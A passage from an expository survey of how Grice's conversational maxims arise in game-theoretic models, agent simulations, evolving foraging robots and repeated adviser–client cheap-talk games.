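- Pragmatic listener: *L*₁(*s* | *u*) ∝ *P*(*s*) × *S*₁(*u* | *s*)

The literal listener starts with the probabilities *P*(*s*) and rules out every state in which the utterance is false. The speaker scores each utterance by the logarithm of the probability that this listener would then give to the true state, minus a penalty *C*(*u*) for length or effort. α determines how strongly she favours utterances with higher scores. The pragmatic listener infers from her utterance the states in which she would probably have said it.

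In the cookie example, suppose that both states are equally likely and both words take equal effort to say. If the tin is empty, the literal listener assigns the true state a probability of 1 after "all" and 1/2 after "some". With α = 1, the speaker chooses each word in proportion to these probabilities, so she says "all" two thirds of the time. If cookies are left, she always says "some". A pragmatic listener who hears "some" is then 75% sure that cookies are left. With α = 4, the speaker chooses the better word more reliably, and the listener is 94% sure.

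Scontras and colleagues rearrange the speaker formula to show where the maxims are. If the literal listener considers all states equally likely, and *N*(*u*) is the number of states in which the utterance is true, the formula becomes

*S*₁(*u* | *s*) ∝ Truth(*u*, *s*) × (1/*N*(*u*))^α × exp(−α*C*(*u*))

The factor 1/*N*(*u*) is larger for utterances that are true in fewer states and so more informative, which corresponds to Quantity. The cost factor favours short and easy utterances, which corresponds to Manner. The paper gives this factor as 1/log *C*(*u*), but that does not follow from the speaker formula. Relation has no factor here. According to the encyclopedia, the payoff function in game-theoretic models represents what the parties consider relevant.

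Truth(*u*, *s*) corresponds to Quality. A false utterance makes the whole product 0, so the speaker never chooses one if a true one is available, however small α is. The other two factors, informativeness and brevity, only produce tendencies that grow with α. Scontras and colleagues see this difference as reflecting the special status that Grice gave to Quality. But the model cannot explain Quality, because the scoring rule builds it in by giving every false utterance a score of minus infinity.

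The same rule applies to a speaker who is unsure of the facts. The model scores an utterance by how closely the listener's beliefs will match the speaker's, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The divergence is infinite if the utterance rules out anything the speaker considers possible, so a babysitter who is 99.9% sure that the tin is empty cannot say "all" to a literal listener.

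### Lifting the ban

Chatain's manuscript is undated, but its latest reference is from 2021 and it was online by November 2024. No journal or conference appears to have published it. The proofs are short and easy to check. One number in the manuscript is wrong, but the error does not affect the argument.

In Chatain's game, the speaker has beliefs about the world and may send any message, and the listener tries to guess those beliefs. Both receive the same payoff, which is highest when the guess is exact. The messages have no meaning in advance, as in Lewis's games. Chatain asks whether there is an equilibrium in which speakers use the messages as a Gricean speaker of English would. Such a speaker must be certain that her message is literally true (Quality) and must not be certain of any stronger message (Quantity). He counts only equilibria in which either party would do worse by changing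 strategy, which excludes babbling, and does not ask how a community would arrive at one.

In the first example, a babysitter always knows whether the cookie tin is empty. If she follows the maxims, she says that "some" of the cookies are gone if any are left, and "all" if none are. The parent can then work out exactly what she believes, so neither could do better. Following the maxims is therefore an equilibrium, even without a ban on lying.

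The babysitter's behaviour is weaker evidence for the maxims than it seems, because it would also fit a language in which "some" literally means "some but not all", and then there would be no implicature to explain. We can tell that English is not such a language because someone who has looked into only a few envelopes can say "some of the envelopes have bills in them" without suggesting that the rest are empty. A fair test of the maxims therefore has to include speakers who lack full information.

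### When the speaker is nearly certain

Let *p* be the probability that the babysitter assigns to the tin being empty. Under the maxims, she says "all" if *p* is exactly 1 and "some" otherwise. Chatain imagines a phone app that monitors the cookies. Half of all babysitters have the app and know whether the tin is empty, so their *p* is either 0 or 1, with equal probability. The other half don't have it, and their *p* is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

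The payoff is a squared-error penalty, like some forecasting scores. If the parent guesses *q*, both get −2(*p* − *q*)², so a perfect guess earns 0 and a near miss loses very little. Under this rule, the parent's best guess after hearing a word is the average *p* of the babysitters who use it.

If every babysitter follows the maxims, only those who are certain say "all", and the parent answers with 1. The quarter with *p* = 0 and the half without the app, whose *p* averages 1/2, say "some". The parent's best answer to "some" is therefore (¼ × 0 + ½ × ½) ÷ ¾ = 1/3.

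A babysitter who is 90% sure that the tin is empty should say "all", although she does not know it to be true. The payoff is about −0.64 if she says "some", which makes the parent guess 1/3, and −0.02 if she says "all", which makes the parent guess 1. Because the payoff is shared, the parent gains as much as she does. The same goes for every babysitter who is more than 2/3 sure, since 2/3 is the midpoint between the two guesses. With this prior, one babysitter in six has a reason to break Quality, so the maxims are not an equilibrium.

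Chatain stops there, but the calculation can continue. Once everyone above 2/3 says "all", the parent should lower the two guesses to 0.19 and 0.93, which lowers the midpoint to 0.56. Further rounds lower the midpoint to 0.52 and then 0.51, and it converges on 1/2. At that point the parent guesses 1/8 on hearing "some" and 7/8 on hearing "all", and neither party can gain by changing.

In this equilibrium "all" is false one time in eight, but the parent is not deceived, because the word now conveys a probability of 7/8. Both parties also do better than under the maxims, with an average loss of about 0.05, compared with 0.17 when "all" requires certainty. Under the strict rule, a babysitter who is 99% sure of "all" must use the same word as one who knows that cookies are left, so the parent cannot tell the two cases apart, even though the difference matters to them.

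Chatain proves that the same failure occurs with any continuous payoff, meaning one that changes only slightly when beliefs change slightly, provided that both words are in use and there are speakers arbitrarily close to certainty. Under the maxims, the parent responds to "some" with a guess below 1. A babysitter close enough to certainty does better by saying "all", which leads the parent to guess 1. The maxims can hold only if nobody is ever nearly certain without being completely certain, and Chatain sees no good reason to assume this.

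### An infinite penalty

A payoff based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence is not continuous. If the parent responds to "all" by ruling out any remaining cookies, a babysitter who is 99.9% sure incurs an infinite loss by saying it, while one who is completely sure loses nothing. A babysitter who is less than certain would therefore not say "all", so the maxims are an equilibrium again, whatever the mix of babysitters.

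The infinite penalty for false certainty serves the same purpose as the ban, but it still does not make the maxims the only outcome. In the app example, the looser code, in which "all" means "more likely than not", is also an equilibrium under this payoff. The parent never rules anything out under that code, so nobody incurs the infinite loss. By the same kind of calculation as before, the average loss is about 0.13 with the looser code, lower than the 0.23 under the maxims.

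Chatain's last case shows that this payoff can also undermine Quantity. Someone asks what is in a cupboard that contains coffee, tea or both. The speaker can answer "coffee", "tea", "coffee or tea" or "coffee and tea". He chooses a population in which 90% of speakers know exactly what is there:

| Share of speakers | What they believe | What the maxims require |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | there is only coffee | "coffee" |
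| 30% | there is only tea | "tea" |
| 30% | there are both | "coffee and tea" |
| 3% | there is coffee, and an even chance of tea | "coffee" |
| 3% | there is tea, and an even chance of coffee | "tea" |
| 4% | only coffee, only tea and both are equally likely | "coffee or tea" |

If speakers follow the maxims, most who say "coffee" know there is no tea, so a listener who hears "coffee" gives tea a probability of only 1/22. "Coffee or tea" comes only from speakers who are equally unsure about all three possibilities, so the listener gives each possibility a probability of 1/3.

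Suppose the speaker knows that there is coffee and thinks there is a 50% chance of tea. The maxims require "coffee", but this would make the listener almost sure that there is no tea. "Coffee or tea" leaves the listener uncertain about tea, but it also suggests that there may be no coffee. The manuscript gives payoffs of −1.96 for "coffee" and −0.41 for "coffee or tea". Recalculation gives about −0.88 for "coffee" and confirms the other figure, so the weaker answer is still better for both parties. The speaker therefore does best to break Quantity, and following the maxims is not an equilibrium.

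Linguists often assume that speakers are well informed unless something indicates otherwise, because this explains why listeners take "coffee" to mean "no tea" rather than "I don't know about tea". Here the assumption causes the problem, because the more often speakers know the whole answer, the more strongly "coffee" suggests that there is no tea, and the more it misleads listeners when the speaker is unsure.

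This example is less damaging than the cookie example because it depends on the small vocabulary. A real speaker would say "coffee, and maybe tea". If the game included that message and "tea, and maybe coffee", each of the six kinds of speaker would have her own message. The listener could then identify her beliefs exactly, and following the maxims would be an equilibrium.

### Possible replies

Chatain considers several ways to defend the maxims, including weakening Quality so that a speaker need only think the probability of her statement exceeds some threshold. He leaves open whether this would work. It does in the app example, where the code with a threshold of 1/2 satisfies both maxims if Quality requires only that the speaker think her statement more likely true than false.

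However, the threshold changes with what speakers tend to know, so it is not a fixed norm. Suppose that a tenth of babysitters know that cookies are left, four tenths know that none are, and the remaining half are spread evenly as before. The threshold then settles at about 0.57.

Chatain also cites an objection by the philosopher Timothy Williamson. In a lottery with 100 tickets, it seems wrong to tell someone "your ticket did not win" before seeing the result, although the statement is 99% likely to be true. The lottery may be a special case, because the listener already knows the odds and would think the speaker knew something more. But the example suggests that a high probability of being true is not always enough to justify saying something.

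Another reply is that guessing the speaker's beliefs is the wrong task for the listener, but simpler tasks do not obviously help. If both parties receive 1 when the parent correctly guesses whether the tin is empty, and 0 otherwise, any babysitter who is more than 50% sure that it is empty should say "all". An exam that does not penalise wrong answers rewards guessing in the same way.

Unequal stakes raise the threshold. If wrongly treating the tin as empty is nine times as bad as wrongly treating it as not empty, the babysitter should say "all" only when she is more than 90% sure. The worse that mistake is, the closer the threshold gets to certainty, but it never reaches certainty as long as the harm is finite. The game that de Jager and van Rooij studied produced Gricean behaviour with poorly informed speakers, but those speakers could say only what they knew to be true.

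The maxims may also describe how people talk even though their talk is not in equilibrium, because speakers or listeners fail to make their best response. This fits the evidence that people reason only a step or two ahead, but even one step is enough to cause the problem. In the app example, a literal listener who hears "some" learns nothing and puts the chance of an empty tin at 1/2. With the squared-error payoff, a babysitter who is more than 75% sure that the tin is empty should therefore say "all" even to this listener. Speakers would reliably follow Quality only if they said what they know without calculating its effect, perhaps from the childhood habit that Grice described, and then the shared payoff would not explain their honesty.

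Finally, one can accept the result and conclude that the maxims do not accurately describe cooperative speech. A babysitter who glances at a tin that looks empty may well say "they ate them all" without checking under the paper lining, and few parents would call her uncooperative.

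## Simple agents that imitate, learn or evolve

DialogBot and the calculating babysitter choose their words by predicting what a listener will do. Much simpler agents can also come to signal honestly and informatively, even when each agent's score counts only its own gains. Grim showed this with agents that cannot reason or form intentions and that change only by copying a more successful neighbour. Other researchers have had more mixed results with robots whose control programs evolve and agents that learn by trial and error.

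### Neighbours on a grid

Each of Grim's agents occupies a fixed square on a grid. Red, yellow and magenta events drift across the grid. An agent caught in a red event gains points if it "acts red" and loses points if it does not. It also loses points if it acts red when there is no red event, so it cannot protect itself by taking every action at once.

In each round, a random 10% of the agents can see what is happening where they are. The others depend on signals from their immediate neighbours. The three signals have fixed meanings, and an agent that hears "red" automatically acts red. If each agent has eight neighbours, as in Grim's Prisoner's Dilemma runs, and everyone who sees an event reports it truthfully, an agent has about a 61% chance of seeing or hearing about the event, compared with 10% without signals.

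Agents differ in three traits, one for each maxim that Grim studied:

- For Quantity, the trait is the probability that an agent signals at all when it sees an event.
- For Quality, it is the probability that the signal names the right colour.
- For Relation, it is how local the agent's reports are. Some agents report only what is happening in their immediate neighbourhood, while others report events from a wider area, which are less likely to affect the agents who hear about them.

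After each generation of 100 rounds, each agent copies the trait of its most successful neighbour if that neighbour has scored higher than it has.

Grim first let one trait vary at a time, starting from a random mixture. Within a few hundred generations, agents with the highest probability of signalling dominated the grid, even when they lost points for signalling. For Quality, he assumed that every agent who saw an event would signal, and the population converged on telling the truth within about 100 generations. For Relation, he assumed that agents were already forthcoming and truthful, and the population converged on relevant signals, again in about 100 generations.

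Grim then let all three traits vary together. Each agent copied only one randomly chosen trait from its most successful neighbour, so the copied trait often had nothing to do with the neighbour's success. The population still reached the highest value of every trait in about 600 generations. This run is the strongest of the four because it does not assume any of the three maxims in order to derive another. Grim illustrates his results with typical runs and does not say how much the runs varied.

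### Storm warnings

In another simulation, Grim looked for something like the inference from "some" to "not all". Storms now come in four grades, and a warning of grade 2 is literally true of a grade 4 storm, just as "there are five apples" is literally true of a basket of ten. An agent gains a point for each grade it correctly prepares for and loses one for each grade it misses or prepares for needlessly. In a grade 4 storm, an agent that prepared only for grade 1 gains one point and loses three.

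Speakers in this simulation always warn their neighbours of a storm and never overstate its grade, but they start with random tendencies to understate it. Listeners start with random tendencies to prepare for a worse storm than they are warned about. Both tendencies fell to their minimum within about 350 generations, so speakers named the full grade and listeners prepared for that grade. The population could in principle have settled on a different convention, with speakers habitually understating the grade and listeners adding a grade to whatever they heard.

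Habitual understatement would have worked less well because there is no warning below grade 1, so storms of grades 1 and 2 would have received the same warning. Listeners reached the final pattern sooner than speakers, which Grim attributes largely to the payoffs. This is probably because an agent's listening habits directly affect its own score, while its speaking habits affect only its neighbours' scores.

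Grim leaves open whether this counts as implicature. His listeners behave as if "two" meant "two and no more", but they do not infer that meaning from what the speaker could have said instead. The simulation also builds in the maxim of Quality, since speakers cannot send a false warning.

### Why honest neighbours prosper

An agent on the grid gains nothing directly from its own honesty, because its score depends on what it hears and therefore on its neighbours' traits. Neighbours copy one another and so tend to be alike. Truthful signalling spreads because agents with honest neighbours are often honest themselves.

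In a simplified version, every agent is either honest or a liar, and each honest neighbour adds 1 point to an agent's score. A lone honest agent among liars scores 0, while each of the eight liars around it scores 1, so it copies one of them and honesty dies out. Four honest agents in a square block each have three honest neighbours and score 3, while the liars around the block score 1 or 2. All twelve liars therefore copy an honest agent, and the block grows from four agents to sixteen.

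Grim had found the same dependence on neighbours in earlier work, in which agents without a common language evolved one call for food and another for predators. An agent that used and understood both calls correctly did worse than its neighbours if none of them did the same, because calling used energy. In a community of such agents, each one that fed alerted the next, so they exploited a passing food source on every round.

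The advantage depends on agents copying their neighbours. Local copying also determined the outcome of Grim's Prisoner's Dilemma runs, where defectors won once imitation became global. He does not report a global version of the maxims simulation, but removing neighbourhoods altogether would probably eliminate honesty's advantage. If agents heard signals from random members of the population, honest agents and liars would receive equally good information and score the same on average. If signalling lowered an agent's score at all, silent agents would do best.

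This fits what Grim reports, partly from private correspondence, about Asher, Sher and Williams (2002). Their evolutionary model had global interaction, and it produced a convention of sincerity only under very strong assumptions about a speaker's immediate gain from telling the truth. Grim's speakers need no such gain, because on the grid the benefits of honesty go mostly to other honest agents.

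### Do the maxims come for free?

Grim concludes that in networks where individuals seek information for their own benefit, behaviour that follows the three maxims will "come for free". His agents look after only their own scores, but none of them gains from another's mistake. A red storm does the same damage to an agent whether or not its neighbour is prepared, so an agent can lie but gains nothing by it.

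In the simplified version of the grid, liars have a motive if each receives a bonus *g* for every neighbour it misleads, perhaps because it can pick up what that neighbour loses. Along a straight border between honest agents and liars, an honest agent has five honest neighbours and scores 5. The liar opposite has three honest neighbours and misleads all eight of its neighbours, so it scores 3 + 8*g*.

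Clustering can outweigh a modest incentive to lie, but not a large one. If *g* is below 1/4, the liar scores less than 5 and copies the honest agent, so honesty still spreads. If *g* is between 1/4 and 5/8, the border doesn't move. The liar outscores the honest agents it can see, but they stay honest because they also have neighbours further from the border who score 8. If *g* is above 5/8, the liar scores more than 8 and the honest agents start to copy it.

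The agents also cannot protect themselves from a liar. They meet the same neighbours in every round, but they do not track who misled them, and they act on every signal they hear. Their words have fixed meanings too. Grim predicted that meanings and maxims would emerge together if he combined this simulation with the one on food and predator calls, but he had not tried it.

### A listener who can refuse

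*The rejection game* (Incurvati and Sbardolini, 2023) starts from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's view that an assertion is a proposal to add something to what the people in a conversation take for granted, and that it succeeds unless someone rejects it. The speaker knows which of two states is true, *p* or *q*, and asserts one of them. The listener does not know the state and either accepts or rejects the assertion. In each cell, the speaker's payoff comes first.

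| | Listener accepts | Listener rejects |
|---|---|---|
| The assertion is true | 1 + λ, 1 | 0, 0 |
| The assertion is false | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |

The speaker wants acceptance, and the listener wants to accept truths and reject falsehoods. The speaker also gives the listener's payoff a weight λ, which Incurvati and Sbardolini call sympathy and which counts only when the listener accepts. If λ is 0, the speaker doesn't care whether what she says is true as long as the listener accepts it.

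In one equilibrium, the speaker always tells the truth and the listener always accepts. Without sympathy, this equilibrium is fragile, because a speaker who lied to a trusting listener would do no worse. In another equilibrium, the speaker always lies and the listener always rejects. The speaker cannot gain by telling the truth to someone who rejects everything, and the listener cannot gain by believing a liar. Incurvati and Sbardolini call this the community of liars. Nobody in it adds to the common stock of information, whereas in the cookie game's swapped code, where "some" and "all" trade meanings, the parent still learns the truth.

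There are more equilibria if the speaker cares which assertion the listener accepts, as a car dealer does. Suppose that one car in four is good, and that the dealer earns 2 when a buyer accepts "this car is good" but only 1 when the buyer accepts "this car is bad". In one equilibrium, the dealer tells the truth about every good car and lies about one bad car in three, and the buyer believes "this car is good" half the time. Half of the cars the dealer calls good are bad, so the buyer can't do better by believing that claim more or less often. The dealer expects to earn 1 whichever claim he makes, so he has no reason to change either. In general, if the favoured claim earns the dealer an extra *x*, the buyer accepts it with probability 1/(1 + *x*), so the buyer believes him less often when he has more to gain from lying.

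Incurvati and Sbardolini also describe a noise equilibrium, in which the speaker makes the favoured claim regardless of the facts and the listener accepts it with a probability equal to its chance of being true. Under their own payoffs, this is not quite an equilibrium. If 70% of cars are good, a buyer who accepts 70% of the claims at random decides correctly 58% of the time, while one who accepts them all decides correctly 70% of the time. Even with this correction, the speaker's words carry no information.

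### Learning to be believed

Incurvati and Sbardolini tested which of these patterns simple learners would reach by simulating players who know nothing about each other's payoffs. Each player keeps a score for every option and chooses an option with a probability proportional to its score. The chosen option's score then rises by the payoff it earned. For example, when λ = 1, a speaker might start with a score of 1 for each of two assertions. If the listener accepts a true one, the speaker will choose it with a probability of 75% the next time the same state comes up. If the listener accepts a false one instead, the speaker will repeat it with a probability of 67%. The players also forget, so in every round a randomly chosen option loses a point if its score is above 1.

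The two states were equally likely, and the speaker had no stake in which one the listener believed. A speaker who chose at random between telling the truth and lying in each state would be truthful in both 25% of the time. Incurvati and Sbardolini ran 500 simulations of up to 100,000 rounds in each of three conditions:

| Can the listener reject? | Is the speaker sympathetic? | Probability of full truthfulness |
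|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | about 22% |
| No | Yes | 27.6% |
| Yes | Yes | close to 100% |

When the listener had to accept everything, the speaker got some reward for every assertion and quickly settled into whichever habit she happened to start with. When the listener could reject assertions, some of her lies got no reward, so she kept trying alternatives. But without sympathy, an accepted lie was rewarded as much as an accepted truth. A speaker who always says "*p*", for instance, is right half the time, so the listener can't clearly learn whether to believe her, and every acceptance strengthens her habit. With both sympathy and rejection, she kept searching until she found the truthful strategy, which brought more reward than the others.

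Other ways of disrupting the speaker's habits did not work as substitutes for sympathy. Random errors led to truthfulness 13% to 19% of the time, a rule of trying something else after a rejection 16% of the time, and the two combined 2% to 11% of the time. All of these rates are worse than chance, although the players very rarely ended up as a community of liars.

Incurvati and Sbardolini conclude that a marginal amount of sympathy is enough. They prove that honest talk is stable for any λ above 0 once the players have reached it, because a speaker who lies to a trusting listener earns 1 instead of 1 + λ. But their simulations set λ to 1, so the speaker values the listener's success as highly as having her own assertion accepted. This brings the model much closer to one with a shared payoff, and the simulations do not show how often learners would arrive at honest talk if λ were, say, 0.05.

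The learners also did worse as the number of states grew. With sympathy and rejection, the speaker was fully truthful 95% of the time with four states, 34% with five and 5% with six. Listeners still accepted about 80% of assertions with five states, and Incurvati and Sbardolini suspect that speakers were exploiting trust they had earned by being honest in some of the states. The drop may be less serious than it looks, because a speaker counts as fully truthful only if she tells the truth in every state. If her honesty in one state were independent of her honesty in the others, a 34% chance of being truthful in all five would mean that she told the truth about 81% of the time in each, which is close to the rate at which listeners accepted her assertions.

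Like Grim's agents, the learners in Incurvati and Sbardolini's simulations can lie but have little to gain from it. A speaker gains nothing extra by making the listener believe *p* when *q* is true. Incurvati and Sbardolini leave to future work the case of a dealer with a bad car to sell, who has a motive to deceive, and the effect of penalties for deceivers.

### Robots that compete for food

Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007), in *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, built a conflict of interest into their experiment. They evolved colonies of ten robots that foraged in an arena three metres square, with food near one corner and poison near the opposite one. Both emitted red light, and a robot could tell them apart only at very close range. Every twentieth of a second, a robot gained a point if it was at the food and lost a point if it was at the poison.

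Each robot could switch on a blue light visible to the others. Using the light carried no penalty, and it had no meaning at the start. But revealing food to the others could put a robot at a disadvantage, because at most eight robots fitted around the food and they sometimes pushed one another away.

A string of artificial genes determined how each robot moved and when it lit up. The researchers started with random genes. After each generation, they selected the genes of some robots, then recombined and mutated them to create the next generation. They did this for 500 generations in a physics-based simulation of 100 colonies, then confirmed that real robots with the evolved genes behaved the same way.

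The researchers made the robots in each colony either clones or unrelated, and selected either the best 20% of individual robots or all the robots from the best 20% of colonies. They repeated each of the four combinations 20 times and compared the colonies with others whose blue lights they had disabled.

| Robots in a colony | Selection | Effect of blue light on foraging |
|---|---|---|
| Clones | Best colonies | Better |
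| Clones | Best individuals | Better |
| Unrelated | Best colonies | Better |
| Unrelated | Best individuals | Worse |

In the first three cases the robots evolved useful signals, though not always the same ones. Among clones selected by colony, 12 of the 20 populations evolved to light up near the food and approach blue light. In the other eight, the robots tended to light up near the poison, and in all but one of those they avoided blue light. The meaning of the light was thus a convention in Lewis's sense, but colonies that signalled food did better, scoring about 260 on average, compared with about 197 for those that signalled poison. None switched in the last 200 generations, because a robot that changed its signals or its responses alone would have disrupted communication.

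When robots were unrelated and the researchers selected the best individuals, the robots tended to emit blue light away from the food. In 17 of the 20 populations, other robots still approached the light. Floreano and colleagues suggest that this behavior evolved in two stages. Early robots lit up at random, but successful ones gathered at the food, so there was more blue light near it and robots that approached the light found food sooner. Once most robots approached blue light, a robot that lit up elsewhere could draw its competitors away from the food. The tendency to approach blue light weakened over the last 200 generations, as one would expect if it had become less useful.

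Unlike Grim's agents, these robots had an incentive to mislead, because a robot that misled its competitors was more likely to keep its place at the food and pass on its genes. Selection by colony removed most of that advantage, because a robot's genes survived only if the whole colony did well. Cloning had a similar effect, because a robot that helped a clone helped an exact copy of its own genes. In both cases the robots evolved as if they partly shared a payoff.

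### Degrees of relatedness

Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2010), in *Relatedness influences signal reliability in evolving robots*, tested five levels of relatedness between these extremes. They defined relatedness as the probability that a robot receiving a signal is a clone of the sender, and varied it from 0 to 1 by mixing clones with other robots in groups of eight. They always selected the best individuals in this experiment, and evolved 30 populations at each level.

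They measured reliability by how well the direction of the blue light predicted the direction of the food, on an index from 0 (no information) to 1 (always a perfect prediction). Relatedness correlated with both reliability (0.58) and foraging performance (0.64). In a control experiment with robots that could not see blue light, relatedness had no significant effect on performance, which suggests that the improvement came from the signals.

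A rule named after the biologist William Hamilton explains why the effect should be gradual. Evolution favours helping another individual if the recipient's gain multiplied by relatedness is greater than the helper's loss. If a robot loses 2 units of food by signalling and another robot gains 5, evolution favours signalling when relatedness is above 0.4. Relatedness works much like sympathy in the rejection game, because each determines how much the other party's success counts for the signaller. Local copying has a similar effect on Grim's grid, where an agent's neighbours tend to share its strategy.

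The total amount of light the robots emitted did not change significantly with relatedness. Among clones, populations that lit up more also foraged much better (a correlation of 0.88), while among unrelated robots they foraged worse (−0.49). An observer could therefore learn little from the number of signals about whether the robots were honest or following anything like the maxim of Quantity, since frequent signals could guide other robots or distract them.

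### Silence near the food

Unrelated competitors can also protect their food by not signalling. Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, studied groups of ten unrelated robots more closely, again selecting the best individuals. They first forced the robots to emit light at random half of the time. As the robots became better at finding food and staying there, the light around it grew brighter. From about the tenth generation on, this light reliably attracted the other robots, even though no robot was signalling where the food was.

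When the researchers let the robots' use of light evolve, this information peaked in generation 16, at about 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1, and then fell sharply until about generation 46. The robots lit up less often everywhere, but the drop was greatest near the food. In Grice's terms, this is a failure of Quantity more than of Quality, because the robots mostly withheld information. Withholding is also safer for them than lying consistently, because if blue light had always come from the side opposite the food, the other robots could have evolved to move away from it.

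The suppression was never complete. Over the last ten generations, 61.5% of the robots never lit up near the food, but 11.2% lit up for more than half of their time there. Mitri and colleagues explain this by the declining benefit of secrecy. When blue light is a good guide to food, robots follow it closely, so one that lights up near food soon attracts others. As the light becomes less informative, robots respond to it less, and one that lights up near food loses little. Selection then becomes too weak to remove the mutations that keep causing robots to light up there. On average, the robots remained slightly attracted to blue light until the end of the experiment.

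The researchers tested this explanation by cutting the mutation rate a hundredfold halfway through the 500 generations. The robots then lit up near the food a third less often. But the light still provided about as much information about the food's location, because fewer harmful mutations also made the robots better foragers, so more of them were at the food.

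## An adviser and a client who meet again

Grim's agents met the same neighbours in every round but kept no record of who had misled them. A client who remembers that an adviser lied to her can stop listening to him, and he then loses whatever her trust would have earned him. Economists have studied whether this prospect can keep a selfish adviser honest. Their models give the two parties separate payoffs and make lying profitable, so they test Grice's hope more directly than games with a shared reward do.

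### A single meeting

The usual starting point is Crawford and Sobel's 1982 model of cheap talk, the one in which Sally could make only rough claims about her ability. Kivinen and Kuzmics (2026) describe a well-known version in *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk*. The speaker knows a number between 0 and 1. The listener considers every value equally likely and chooses an action. Each party loses the squared distance between that action and the one they wanted. The speaker always wants a higher action than the listener does, by a fixed amount called the bias.

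Suppose an adviser knows what share of a client's savings should go into a fund. He earns fees from the fund, so he wants her to invest 10 percentage points more than is right for her. If she believed exact figures, he would overstate each by 10 points. But he can credibly tell her whether the right share is below or above 30%. She responds to "below" by investing 15% and to "above" by investing 65%, the midpoints of the two ranges. If the right share is exactly 30%, he wants 40%, which is halfway between her two responses, so he doesn't care which message he sends. He prefers 15% when the right share is lower and 65% when it is higher, so he has no reason to lie.

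Crawford and Sobel proved that every equilibrium divides the scale into ranges like this, and that a larger bias allows fewer of them. Three ranges are possible only if the bias is below about 8 points, and at 25 points or more only babbling is possible. With a bias of 10 points, the two-range code cuts the client's average loss from 0.083 under babbling to 0.031, and the adviser's from 0.093 to 0.041. If the adviser gave exact advice and the client believed it, her loss would fall to 0 and the adviser's to 0.01, so both would prefer it.

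Some conflicts of interest prevent even roughly honest advice. Suppose the adviser is instead selling a product that is good with probability 0.4. He knows whether it is good, and he earns 1 if the client buys it, good or bad. She gains 1 by buying a good product and loses 1 by buying a bad one, so she buys only if she thinks it has at least a 0.5 chance of being good. If she believed him, he would call every product good, so she ignores him, as Rayco ignored Sally, and doesn't buy. If they meet only once, every equilibrium is a form of babbling, and both get 0. If he were honest and she believed him, each would get 0.4 on average.

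### A sale today or trust tomorrow

Now suppose they meet repeatedly, each time over a new product with the same odds, and the client always learns afterwards whether the product was good. She believes the adviser until she catches him lying, and never again. Game theorists call this strategy a grim trigger, and Kivinen and Kuzmics identify it with the proverb "Fool me once, shame on you. Fool me twice, shame on me."

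Whether it works depends on how much the adviser cares about the future. Economists express this with a discount factor δ between 0 and 1. A payoff at the next meeting is worth δ times the same payoff today, a payoff at the meeting after that is worth δ² times as much, and so on. The discount factor can represent impatience or the chance that there will be another meeting. A payoff of 1 at every future meeting is worth δ + δ² + δ³ + … = δ/(1 − δ).

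An adviser with a bad product has two options:

- If he tells the truth, he earns nothing today but keeps the client's trust, which is worth 0.4 at each later meeting, or 0.4δ/(1 − δ) in total.
- If he lies, he earns 1 today and nothing afterwards.

The adviser does best to be honest if 0.4δ/(1 − δ) is at least 1, so δ must be at least 1/1.4, or about 0.71. If δ is the chance of meeting again, he must expect at least 2.5 more meetings, the average number of honest meetings needed to make one sale. The client's threat is itself an equilibrium, because it repeats the babbling equilibrium of a single meeting.

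If she detects a lie only with probability *q*, he needs more patience to stay honest. Lying then loses him his future earnings only with that probability, so the condition becomes 0.4*q*δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 1.

| Lies the client detects | Discount factor needed | Further meetings he must expect |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.71 | 2.5 |
| Half | 0.83 | 5 |
| A quarter | 0.91 | 10 |
| One in ten | 0.96 | 25 |

The client can also mistake honest advice for a lie. If she does so once in 50 meetings, her trust will last only 50 meetings on average, even if the adviser never lies.

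The client can be a different person each time. *Persuasion for the Long-Run* (Best and Quigley, 2016) gives an example in which a construction firm proposes projects to a succession of mayors who each serve one term. A third of the projects are good for the city. Every mayor can look up what the firm said about earlier projects and how they turned out, which is enough for the mayors to punish a lie. The firm can be honest in equilibrium if its discount factor is above 0.75, by the same calculation with a prior of one third.

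If both parties know which meeting will be their last, the adviser has no incentive to be honest. He has nothing to lose at the last meeting, so he would lie, and the client therefore ignores him. Since the client will ignore him then whatever he does earlier, he has no reason to be honest at the meeting before either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier meeting.

Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay (2020), in *Starting small to communicate*, found a way around this when the speaker is unsure of the listener's motives. In their model, the speaker wants decisions that match the facts, while the listener may secretly be biased. At the end of each period, the speaker learns what the listener decided, and the listener learns what the speaker knew. A biased listener sometimes makes the decision the speaker wants, to hide her bias and keep receiving information. In the equilibria that are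 best for both players and depend on the past only through the listener's reputation, the speaker tells her everything, except perhaps in the first period, as long as she has always made the decision the speaker wants. If her possible bias is large, the stakes start small and grow, so that she always has more to lose later.

### The folk theorem

Honesty is one of many outcomes that repetition makes possible. According to the folk theorem, if the adviser and client are patient enough and can observe each other's behaviour well enough, they can sustain in equilibrium any achievable pair of average payoffs that gives each of them more than they can guarantee themselves whatever the other does. The equilibrium is also subgame perfect, which means that carrying out a threat would itself be an equilibrium.

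In the product example both guaranteed payoffs are 0, because the client can refuse everything and the adviser then sells nothing. The folk theorem therefore covers payoffs of almost exactly 0.4 each. It also covers arrangements that are barely better than babbling, and one in which the adviser is honest and the client knowingly buys every third bad product, which gives the adviser 0.6 and the client 0.2.

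The grim trigger needs a client who eventually learns the truth. Margaria and Smolin (2017), in *Dynamic Communication with Biased Senders*, proved a folk theorem for cheap talk in which she never does. Their theorem rests on several assumptions:

- The adviser's payoff depends only on what the client does, not on the facts.
- The client is also patient, and everyone can see what she does.
- The facts may change gradually from one meeting to the next, but the distant past says almost nothing about the present.
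- Both parties see the outcome of a random draw before each meeting.
- Information is worth something to the client.

The client can make the adviser's total income independent of what he says. Suppose she aims to buy in 40% of meetings. If she has followed his advice for 100 meetings and bought 45 times, she ignores him and refuses the next dozen or so products, until her purchases are back at 40%. If she has bought only 35 times, she buys the next eight or nine products whatever he says. Margaria and Smolin's version also gives earlier sales more weight, because the adviser discounts later ones. He cannot change his total by lying, so he may as well tell the truth. As the parties become more patient, these corrections take up a smaller share of the meetings, and the client makes fully informed decisions nearly all the time.

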